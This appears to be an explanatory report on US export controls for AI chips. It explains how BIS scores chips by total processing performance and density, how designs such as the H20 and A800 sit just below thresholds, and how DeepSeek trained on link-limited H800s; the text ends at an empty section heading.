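# Per-chip export control thresholds and the aggregate performance of AI systems

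## How US chip controls work and what an AI cluster is

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require sellers to get government permission before shipping powerful chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced these controls in October 2022 and has revised them many times since. Most of the rules apply to chips individually, based on each chip's computing speed and its speed per square millimetre of silicon.

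AI developers, however, train and run large models on thousands of chips wired together. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, has responded to the controls by joining many weaker chips into very large systems. The central question about these controls is therefore how far a per-chip threshold also limits the whole system. The government's own case for the controls is based on what whole systems can do. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a BIS press release, describes AI capabilities that depend on supercomputing and gives military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence as examples of their use.

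### Licenses, lists and foreign-made chips

The controls usually require a license for a sale rather than forbidding it outright. The seller has to apply to BIS and may ship only once BIS approves. An applicant's chances depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the applicant gives them grounds to approve it. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way.

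AI chips bound for China long faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of them, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The same chips still face a presumption of denial if they are shipped to China from a third country or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere.

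Exporters check the Commerce Control List to learn whether a product needs a license. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. A server can also fit other entries, for example because it encrypts data, so BIS (2023) added matching paragraphs to nine other entries to keep machines with controlled chips under the AI chip rules. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a score for its peak computing rate, and on its TPP divided by the area of its silicon.

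Geography complicates this. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's leading chips, and a rule about goods leaving American ports would miss a chip that travelled straight from Taiwan to China. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by extending US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. For AI chips, BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations that defines their scope, sets out two tests:

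- The product test has two halves. The item must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the matching paragraphs, and it must also be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. A single "major component" of the plant is enough, and that term covers any equipment essential to production, testing machines included.
- The destination test is very easy to meet, since it covers any location worldwide.

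The rule can apply even if the chip contains no American parts, unlike the older "de minimis" test, under which a foreign-made product generally comes under US rules once controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value (10 percent for a few destinations). A chip that passes the two tests is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which means that BIS has authority over it. The exporter must still check whether the particular shipment needs a license.

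License requirements apply to goods that cross a border or change hands. Renting computing time over the internet involves neither, and BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until November 2026, US controls did not stop a data center from renting Chinese customers the chips it could not have shipped to them. The legality of such earlier arrangements is in some dispute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS made "contestable assertions" about it in the November rule.

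### From one rack to a hall of racks

Training a large AI model takes many chips because a single chip is too slow. The research group Epoch AI puts the peak rate of the Ascend 950DT, the stronger version of Huawei's 2026 chip, at 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If training a model took 10^25 operations, a round number chosen for illustration, and the chip achieved 40 percent of its peak rate in practice, one chip would need about 800 years. Ten thousand chips would need about a month if they kept up the same efficiency. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI.

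Serving a model, which means answering users' requests after training, also takes many chips because of the memory required. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. The Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips can barely hold the model, with almost no room left for the working data of each conversation. The system also has to read the parameters repeatedly as it generates an answer. A company with many users runs many copies of the model at once, so it too needs thousands of chips.

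Chips that share a task have to exchange results, and the speed of that exchange affects how well the whole machine performs. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a single cabinet of computing equipment, holds 72 chips joined by the fastest links the company makes. The chips can split a single layer of a model among themselves, swap partial results, and move on to the next layer together. A set of chips joined this closely is called a scale-up domain, and it runs a model almost as one machine.

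A hall with 140 such racks holds a little over 10,000 chips. A slower network, called the scale-out network, connects the racks' scale-up domains into a cluster. In a simple arrangement, each rack trains its own copy of the model on a different portion of the data, and the racks combine their corrections at the end of each step. A slower network is enough for this because the racks exchange data far less often than the chips inside a rack do. Engineers try to keep work that needs constant exchange inside the scale-up domain and use the scale-out network for the rest.

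A scale-up domain can span multiple racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks into one domain, a design known as a supernode.

None of these links is free. While a chip waits for data from its neighbours its computing units sit idle, and the larger the cluster, the more time goes into communication. The share of peak computing rate that a real workload achieves is the system's utilization. A rough expression for what the system delivers is

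R = N × p × u

where N is the number of chips, p is the peak rate of one chip and u is utilization. A per-chip threshold restricts p. It leaves N alone, and it touches u only where it also limits how fast chips can exchange data.

Suppose a buyer wants 10,000 fast chips running at 40 percent utilization but can get only chips half as fast, and the larger cluster runs at 30 percent utilization. The buyer then needs about 26,700 of the slower chips to match the original system. The threshold has increased the chips, electricity and engineering needed for the same performance. Whether it also limits the performance a buyer can reach depends on whether anyone can obtain 26,700 chips.

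### Where the chips come from

Public debate often fails to distinguish between chips sold to China from abroad, chips designed in China but made abroad, and chips both designed and made in China. US law applies a different tool to each.

The thresholds in 3A090 were designed for chips sold to China from abroad, such as Nvidia's. The license requirement applies to these chips directly, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Buying through a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the requirement, because Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have also needed a license since November 2023, and BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that they still do, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ("D:5" is the regulations' label for countries under a US arms embargo, including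 China.) For these sales, a chip above a threshold needs a license, and a chip below every threshold can be bought in any quantity unless another rule applies to the total or restricts the buyer.

US controls on chips designed in China but made abroad apply mainly through the foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foreign direct product rule covers the finished chip when it is shipped back to the Chinese designer, and a separate clause of the rule covers the design files that the designer sends out. When a foundry wants to ship an advanced logic chip, the regulations presume that the chip falls under 3A090 and is meant for data centers unless the foundry shows otherwise.

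The US also restricts exports by company, regardless of a chip's computing score, through the Entity List. The list names companies that need a license for goods other buyers can get freely. A footnote beside some names, including Huawei's, extends the requirement to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, so a foundry that knowingly makes chips for such a company needs a license however slow the chips are. This rule is much stricter on paper than any threshold, but it had a large gap in practice. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found computing dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

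Chips both designed and made in China are the hardest for US controls to restrict. No US threshold directly forbids a Chinese company from designing a chip of any speed and having it made in China. Huawei increasingly depends on such chips, and Epoch AI expects its Ascend 950 to rely much more heavily than its predecessor on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

BIS nevertheless asserts some authority over such chips. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS reasoned that any Chinese-designed chip above the 3A090 thresholds was probably designed with American software, made on equipment derived from American technology, or both. That would make it subject to the EAR even if it never left China. Sending the design to the foundry, and the finished chip back to the designer, would then have required a license that probably nobody had. General Prohibition 10 bars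 anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item knowing that a violation has occurred or will occur. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips it presumes involve such a violation, and warned companies in the United States and abroad of fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges.

The warning matters much more to a bank or a cloud company that does business in the United States than to a Chinese firm that buys Ascend chips in Shenzhen and has no American suppliers to lose. The argument behind it also relies on what is "likely" true of a whole class of chips, without findings about particular ones.

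The controls that most limit chip production inside China apply to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, SMIC can't match TSMC's manufacturing because of restrictions on advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and memory is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. For chips made in China, N in the formula above therefore depends on factories and their supplies, not on export licenses.

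### The rules in order

The list below gives the main steps, with the date by which each is usually known. Some took effect weeks later.

- October 2022: BIS created 3A090 and 4A090 and placed its first controls on supercomputers and advanced chipmaking in China.
- October 2023: BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, from the test for a restricted chip, and added performance density.
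- April 2024: BIS corrected and clarified the 2023 rules.
- October 2024: BIS opened a route for data centers abroad that it had vetted in advance.
- December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and two more foreign direct product rules, and put 140 companies and organisations on the Entity List, as described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
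- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and in the same week a rule on the checks that foundries must make.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and published its warning about Ascend chips on the same day.
- September 2025: BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more, then in November suspended the change until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).
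- January 2026: BIS allowed case-by-case review for chips of the H200 class, after President Trump had announced that the US would permit such sales in return for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra (2026) recounts.
- November 2026: BIS required a license for chips bound for data centers that provide more than a set total of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

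## How a single chip is scored: total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS introduced total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, the two scores that largely decide whether a chip falls under ECCN 3A090. TPP replaced a 2022 measure that exporters had struggled to apply, partly because the rule did not define an "operation". BIS kept the old threshold of 4,800 and spelled out the calculation. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the list, shows that the formulas and thresholds were still in force in August 2026.

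### The two formulas

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate operation, and the technical notes to 3A090 build the score on it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ in size, the exporter uses the larger.

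Multiplying speed by bit length puts arithmetic at different bit lengths on one scale. Many chips run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so whether a chip exceeded a limit on raw speed could depend on which figure the exporter picked. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's scores still differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

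Exporters also have to use the speed for "dense" calculations. Nvidia's chips can run up to twice as fast on "sparse" data, in which at least two of every four values are zero, and its datasheets often list the sparse figure. Using that figure in the formula would double the chip's score.

The second formula is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and only some of the silicon in a finished chip counts as "applicable". Logic dies, which do the computing, count if their transistors are non-planar, meaning they stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Chipmakers have used such transistors in advanced processes since roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generation. Memory stacks beside the logic dies do not count.

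Under BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), which the law firm Morgan Lewis summarises in *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), the exporter has to measure the area of the whole logic die, including the fast working memory built into it. If a package holds several small dies (chiplets), the exporter adds up the areas of the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors and leaves out those with planar transistors.

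These choices affect how a designer can lower a chip's performance density. Switching off part of an advanced die lowers it, since the TPP falls while the area stays the same. Adding a cheap die from an old production line doesn't, because that die's area is not counted.

The exporter similarly sums TPP over all the processing units on the chip. Two dies in one package therefore get a combined score, while chips in separate packages get separate scores, even if they share a circuit board and work on the same task.

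### The tiers

BIS sorts data center chips into two tiers. The stricter tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below those thresholds. It includes chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. The table shows how the conditions combine. "Free" in the table means that the chip's score does not bring it under 3A090.

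| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Free | Free | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Free | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

A seller needs a license to ship a data center chip in the 3A090.a tier to China. For a 3A090.b chip, the seller can instead notify BIS under the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) license exception. Officials then have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license.

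BIS created the lower tier because a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems on such chips. This implies some concern about quantity, and sellers state in a notification how many chips they plan to ship. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a set of corrections that BIS issued in April 2024, lets one notification cover several shipments to the same buyer as long as they stay within the stated quantity and value. But BIS did not set a maximum quantity.

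The table covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers. Other chips, such as those in gaming cards, are outside 3A090 if their TPP is under 4,800, whatever their density. At 4,800 or more, they fall under 3A090.a, but the seller can use the notification route. BIS added this exclusion to keep the controls from gradually spreading to consumer products as those products became faster.

### Scoring the H200, the H20 and the Ascend 910C

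Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same computing die, with an area of 814 square millimetres, and have the same TPP. Nvidia's specifications give a dense rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Both figures are more than three times the 3A090.a thresholds.

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists it among several chips that Nvidia adapted for China by disabling computing cores or the links between chips. The H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100 but performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion multiply-accumulates:

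TPP = 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 is well short of 3A090.a, because its TPP is under 4,800 and its density is under 5.92. It comes much closer to 3A090.b. Its density is high enough for that tier at a TPP of 2,400, but its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, too low. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also fall under 3A090.b if its density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is about 9 percent below that. A seller therefore did not even have to notify BIS on account of the H20's score.

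Two smaller Nvidia chips for China are also close to the thresholds. By their reported specifications, the L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 threshold. The L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, below the 1,600 at which density starts to matter. Each chip falls just under a different threshold, which strongly suggests that Nvidia designed them around the rules.

Huawei's Ascend 910C holds two computing dies in one package, so the exporter would add their performance together. Most published figures for the chip's speed are between 750 and 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 12,000 to 12,800. The two dies have a combined area of roughly 1,330 square millimetres, so the performance density is between 9 and 10. The chip is far above the 3A090.a threshold, and either die alone would also exceed it. BIS bases its claim of authority over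 the Ascend line on this score.

### Whether density stops buyers from combining smaller chips

BIS added performance density to the rule because, it argued, buyers could otherwise purchase a larger number of smaller data center chips that together would be just as powerful. Officials gave reporters the same explanation in October 2023, saying they wanted to prevent "chiplet workarounds" that string chips together, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

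Suppose a designer divided the H200's die into four equal chips. Each would have about 204 square millimetres of silicon and a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and the four together would have the same peak rate as the original. A rule based on TPP alone would let a buyer order any number of them. The density test still covers them, because each has the same performance density as the H200, 19.4. Nvidia's L4, a small data center chip, is a real example. Its TPP is only about 1,940, but its area is 294 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a.

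However, the density test does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. If the designer divided the same die into ten chips instead of four, each would score 1,583 and none would be controlled. For very dense chips, the 2023 rule raised the number of pieces needed from four to ten without increasing the amount of silicon.

The next table shows several ways to match the peak rate of one H200 using data center chips whose scores fall outside the controls. The H20 is a real product, and the others are hypothetical designs at the edge of the permitted range.

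| Chip | TPP of each | Chips needed | Total logic silicon (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, for comparison | 15,832 | 1 | 814 |
| Small chip as dense as the H200 | 1,599 | 10 | about 820 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 7 | about 5,700 |
| Chip just under TPP 2,400 and density 3.2 | 2,399 | 7 | about 5,250 |
| Large chip just under density 1.6 | 3,958 | 4 | about 9,900 |

Above a TPP of 1,600, the density limits make combining chips expensive. For the same peak rate as an H200, a chip with a density just under 3.2 needs about six times as much silicon, and a chip just under 1.6 needs about twelve times as much. Each chip in the last row would also need at least three dies in its package, because a lithography machine can print a die of at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. There seems to be little reason to build such a large chip to save three or six chips.

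The table understates the overhead of the ten-chip route, which looks almost negligible by comparison. Every chip needs its own package, memory and connections, and the circuits for those connections take up die area that does not shrink along with the computing units. The L2 is a more realistic example of what a company might sell in this range. Matching one H200 would take eleven L2s, with about 3,200 square millimetres of silicon in total. The table also leaves out the time that ten chips would lose waiting for one another.

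The ten small dies would score 15,832 together and need a license if a manufacturer put them in one package, but they don't need one in ten separate packages. Mounting the separate packages in the same server does not change this, because ECCN 4A090 covers a computer only if at least one chip inside it reaches a 3A090 threshold by itself. BIS confirmed in 2023 that both entries are based on the performance of a single chip, and contrasted them with an older measure for computers that adds up the performance of several chips.

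*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the export controls assume restricted buyers cannot get equivalent computing power by aggregating weaker chips, but provide no means of preventing it. This is right about the number of chips, which 3A090 does not limit. But it understates the effect of the density test, which makes most of the larger uncontrolled chips poor value.

The number of uncontrolled chips needed to match a leading chip also grows as leading chips improve. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. They put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and estimated that recent policy changes could shrink it to 3.54 times. These ratios are consistent with comparing a leading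 chip with a TPP of about 56,000 to the H20 and the H200, respectively. A buyer would need 24 H20s to match such a chip, or about 35 of the small chips scoring 1,599. A fixed threshold therefore becomes more restrictive relative to the best hardware, even though the buyer can still get the same chips as before.

Gaming chips offer another route, because the exclusion for them has no density test below 4,800. Four gaming chips that each scored 4,799, at any performance density, would together exceed the peak rate of an H200. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that pooling consumer cards for a training run, if it worked well, would be a major problem for any system for verifying limits on AI development. It also suggests that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large attempt.

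Such pooling is more plausible in one building than across many homes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls it unlikely that anyone will ever train the most powerful models of their time on many home computers. A company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards would avoid the slow internet links between homes, but it would still have to work with each card's limited memory and connections.

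### The case for a simple line

BIS scores chips one at a time, even though buyers can combine chips that are free of the controls, mainly so that a seller can apply the rule before shipping anything. The seller looks up the chip's speed, does a short calculation and compares the result with a fixed number. It does not need to know what the buyer already owns. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the result a "bright line", and a customs officer can check a shipment against it by model number.

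A rule about whole systems requires much more of the seller than a rule about single chips, because a buyer can expand a system after the sale by adding parts, which does not change any chip's TPP. During the 2023 consultation, a company pointed out to BIS that a Chinese computing center could be below a system-wide limit when it bought its equipment and quietly expand later with parts from other suppliers, so sellers might need statements from every computing center in China, whatever its size. BIS replied that it expected sellers only to review the information they had, not to collect statements from every computer user. This reduces the burden on sellers, but they still have incomplete information about the system.

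The score is not always easy to obtain, because manufacturers usually publish speeds but often not die areas. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reports that BIS told exporters who lacked a chip's density to authorise BIS to ask the designer or manufacturer, and added that BIS would probably already have the figure. Since April 2024, BIS has required notifications to include the TPP, the density and a datasheet or similar document showing the chip's intended purpose and marketing. Deciding whether a company markets a chip for data centers also requires judgement.

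BIS trusts datasheets less when the chip comes from a foundry. It presumes that a foundry's advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a. A datasheet from an approved or authorised designer can overcome this presumption, but assurances from other customers cannot. The foundry can also overcome it by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with a somewhat higher limit from 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The foundry can estimate the transistor count itself from the dies' area and manufacturing process, but either it or an approved packaging company must package the chip.

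Like TPP, the transistor test applies to each chip separately and doesn't account for many small chips being used together. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the small chip in the table above, with a tenth of the H100's silicon, would have about 8 billion. A foundry could easily clear that chip. Separate restrictions on the buyer, such as those on Huawei, would still apply.

CSET tried out the thresholds on more than 900 AI chip products. For each product, its researchers looked for the TPP, the performance density and evidence that the maker designed or marketed it for data centers. They gave priority to checking products with a TPP of 1,600 or more. They could not calculate the density of some products because they could not find the die area.

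The score can catch products that BIS probably did not have in mind, including some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. In CSET's results, three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full license for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon data center processors to fall into the notification tier. CPU makers had been adding circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, which raises the TPP, and some cloud companies had begun to run AI models on these processors.

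CPUs were also harder to score. Their makers rarely publish the number used in the formula, so CSET usually had to calculate it by multiplying each core's operations per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. BIS had not specified whether to use a CPU's normal clock speed or its faster "boost" speed. CSET expected US companies to respond by disabling the matrix circuits in processors for China, much as Nvidia had done with its AI chips.

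There is some evidence that the threshold worked for the chips it was mainly meant to restrict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that the October 2023 definition covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the controls. The smuggling suggests that buyers did not see unrestricted chips as a full substitute for the restricted ones, or they would have had little reason to take the risk. But the legal route did not close completely, since Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until April 2025.

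### What the score leaves out

TPP is a theoretical maximum. CSET notes that this kind of calculation assumes good cooling, data that is always ready in the processor's registers, and memory that never slows the work. Real programs rarely come close to these conditions, and how close they come depends partly on software, which the formula leaves out. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore have very different utilization.

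The clearest omission from TPP is memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and its memory is about 40 percent faster, yet both chips have a TPP of 15,832. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. When a chip generates text for users, memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does, so the H20 is much better at this work than you would expect from its score.

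The omission matters even more for a group of chips. Seven H20s match one H200 in peak computing rate, but together they have almost five times as much memory and nearly six times the memory bandwidth, so a buyer who wants to serve models to users may need far fewer than seven to replace one H200.

This problem has grown over time because chips' computing speed has improved faster than their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth in Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit computing speed doubled more than twice as often. As the gap widens, the peak computing rate becomes a weaker guide to how much useful work a chip can do.

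BIS has covered part of this gap with other rules. Paragraph 3A090.c restricts high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. It does not cover memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing (eCFR), so the H20's memory did not affect its classification. When BIS opened case-by-case review to some stronger chips in January 2026, it did include a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, alongside a TPP limit of 21,000 (BIS, 2026).

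The score also leaves out the links between chips, because BIS dropped the interconnect test when it added density. The H20 kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, so buyers could connect many H20s without the delays that slower links would cause. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license for the H20 based on its memory and interconnect bandwidth rather than its TPP.

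## Limits on how fast a chip can exchange data

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a license to export a chip to China only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers chips that computed quickly but had slower links, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a leading model on them.

### The 600 GB/s test

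The original text of ECCN 3A090, which BIS published in October 2022, set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP
- a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips

The exporter calculated the transfer rate by adding up the traffic in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except the links to its working memory. The total included the connection to the server's main processor and the links to other AI chips. The rule also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" such a rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by slowing the links with a setting that the buyer could change back.

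Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, has a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have set both thresholds to catch it.

The argument for limiting link speed is that chips with slower links take longer to exchange data. Suppose a chip computes for 10 milliseconds and then sends 1.8 gigabytes to its neighbours. Links rated at 900 GB/s carry 450 GB/s each way, so the transfer takes 4 milliseconds and the whole step takes 14. Links rated at 400 GB/s carry 200 GB/s each way, so the transfer takes 9 milliseconds and the step takes 19, which is 36 percent longer. The buyer would need more chips or more time for the same training run.

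This argument holds only if the chip waits for the transfer to finish. If engineers can arrange the work so that the chip computes on one batch of data while it sends another, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two activities. In the example, both chips would then finish in 10 milliseconds, even though one has slower links.

The test also excluded fast chips that are hard to combine. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, has a computing score of about 5,300 but no direct links to other cards, so the 2022 version of 3A090 did not cover it.

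BIS instead used an either-or test for a lower-level entry, 3A991.p. According to Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, a chip fell under that entry if it reached either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. If a chip met both conditions, cutting one feature would not take it out of the entry. But 3A991.p required a license only for destinations under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea, so it did little to keep chips out of China.

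### The A800 and the H800

Because 3A090 required both conditions, Nvidia had to change only one feature to take a chip outside it, and it chose to slow the links. In November 2022, The Express Tribune reported that Nvidia had told Reuters that a new chip for China, the A800, had gone into production in the third quarter and "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. By March 2023, Nvidia had also introduced the H800, a version of the H100. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it by then, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

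The table compares the versions of these chips with the fastest links.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 312 | 989.5 | about 989 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | about 15,800 |
| Links between chips, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
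| Under 3A090 in October 2022? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Under 3A090 after the October 2023 rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The A800's link speed is a third lower than the A100's, and the H800's is less than half the H100's. Little else changed in either chip. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* found that the A800's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly the same. The H800 also has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

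Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, considered the A800, with its slower links, a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*.

### How DeepSeek trained a model on H800s

The best public evidence on this comes from DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes training it on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight chips each. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of that year.

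The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The main stage trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. Almost every layer contains 256 small networks called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results. DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication would take about as long as the computation, so chips that did one after the other would do useful arithmetic only about half the time.

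The engineers changed how they divided the work, when the chips communicated, where tokens could go, and the number format.

**Dividing the work.** In training, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips and depends heavily on fast links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper from the company (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), attributes this choice to the H800's reduced link speed. DeepSeek instead divided the layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. This needs less communication, but chips sit idle while the line fills and empties. The idle time took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

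**Overlapping communication with computing.** A scheduling method called DualPipe feeds batches of data into both ends of the assembly line. While a chip computes on one batch, the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the communication time overlapped with computing. Each chip must hold two copies of its share of the parameters. The engineers also had to use 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, about 15 percent, for moving data instead of arithmetic.

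Inside an H800 server, the links between chips carry 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable. The InfiniBand network between servers carries 50 GB/s per chip, or about 40 in practice. DeepSeek therefore sent each token over the network only once per destination server, and the faster internal links then passed it to the right chips. It also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token's eight experts could otherwise have been in eight different servers, so the restriction halved the worst-case network traffic. This meant changing the model to suit the hardware, because a token could no longer always use its eight highest-scoring experts.

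**Using smaller numbers.** Most large models had been trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the chip's speed and halves the data sent to the experts, though the results still came back in 16 bits. But the H800 adds up 8-bit products with limited precision, and in one test the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek worked around this by moving the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

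With these changes, each chip achieved about 385 trillion useful operations per second, or 39 percent of its 16-bit peak. According to Zhao and colleagues, training took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing by the reported 2.664 million GPU hours gives nearly the same rate, 386 trillion operations per second. Both sets of figures come from DeepSeek, so the match shows that they are consistent but does not independently verify them. The 39 percent also somewhat overstates how fully the chip was used, because its 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak.

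### What the DeepSeek case proves

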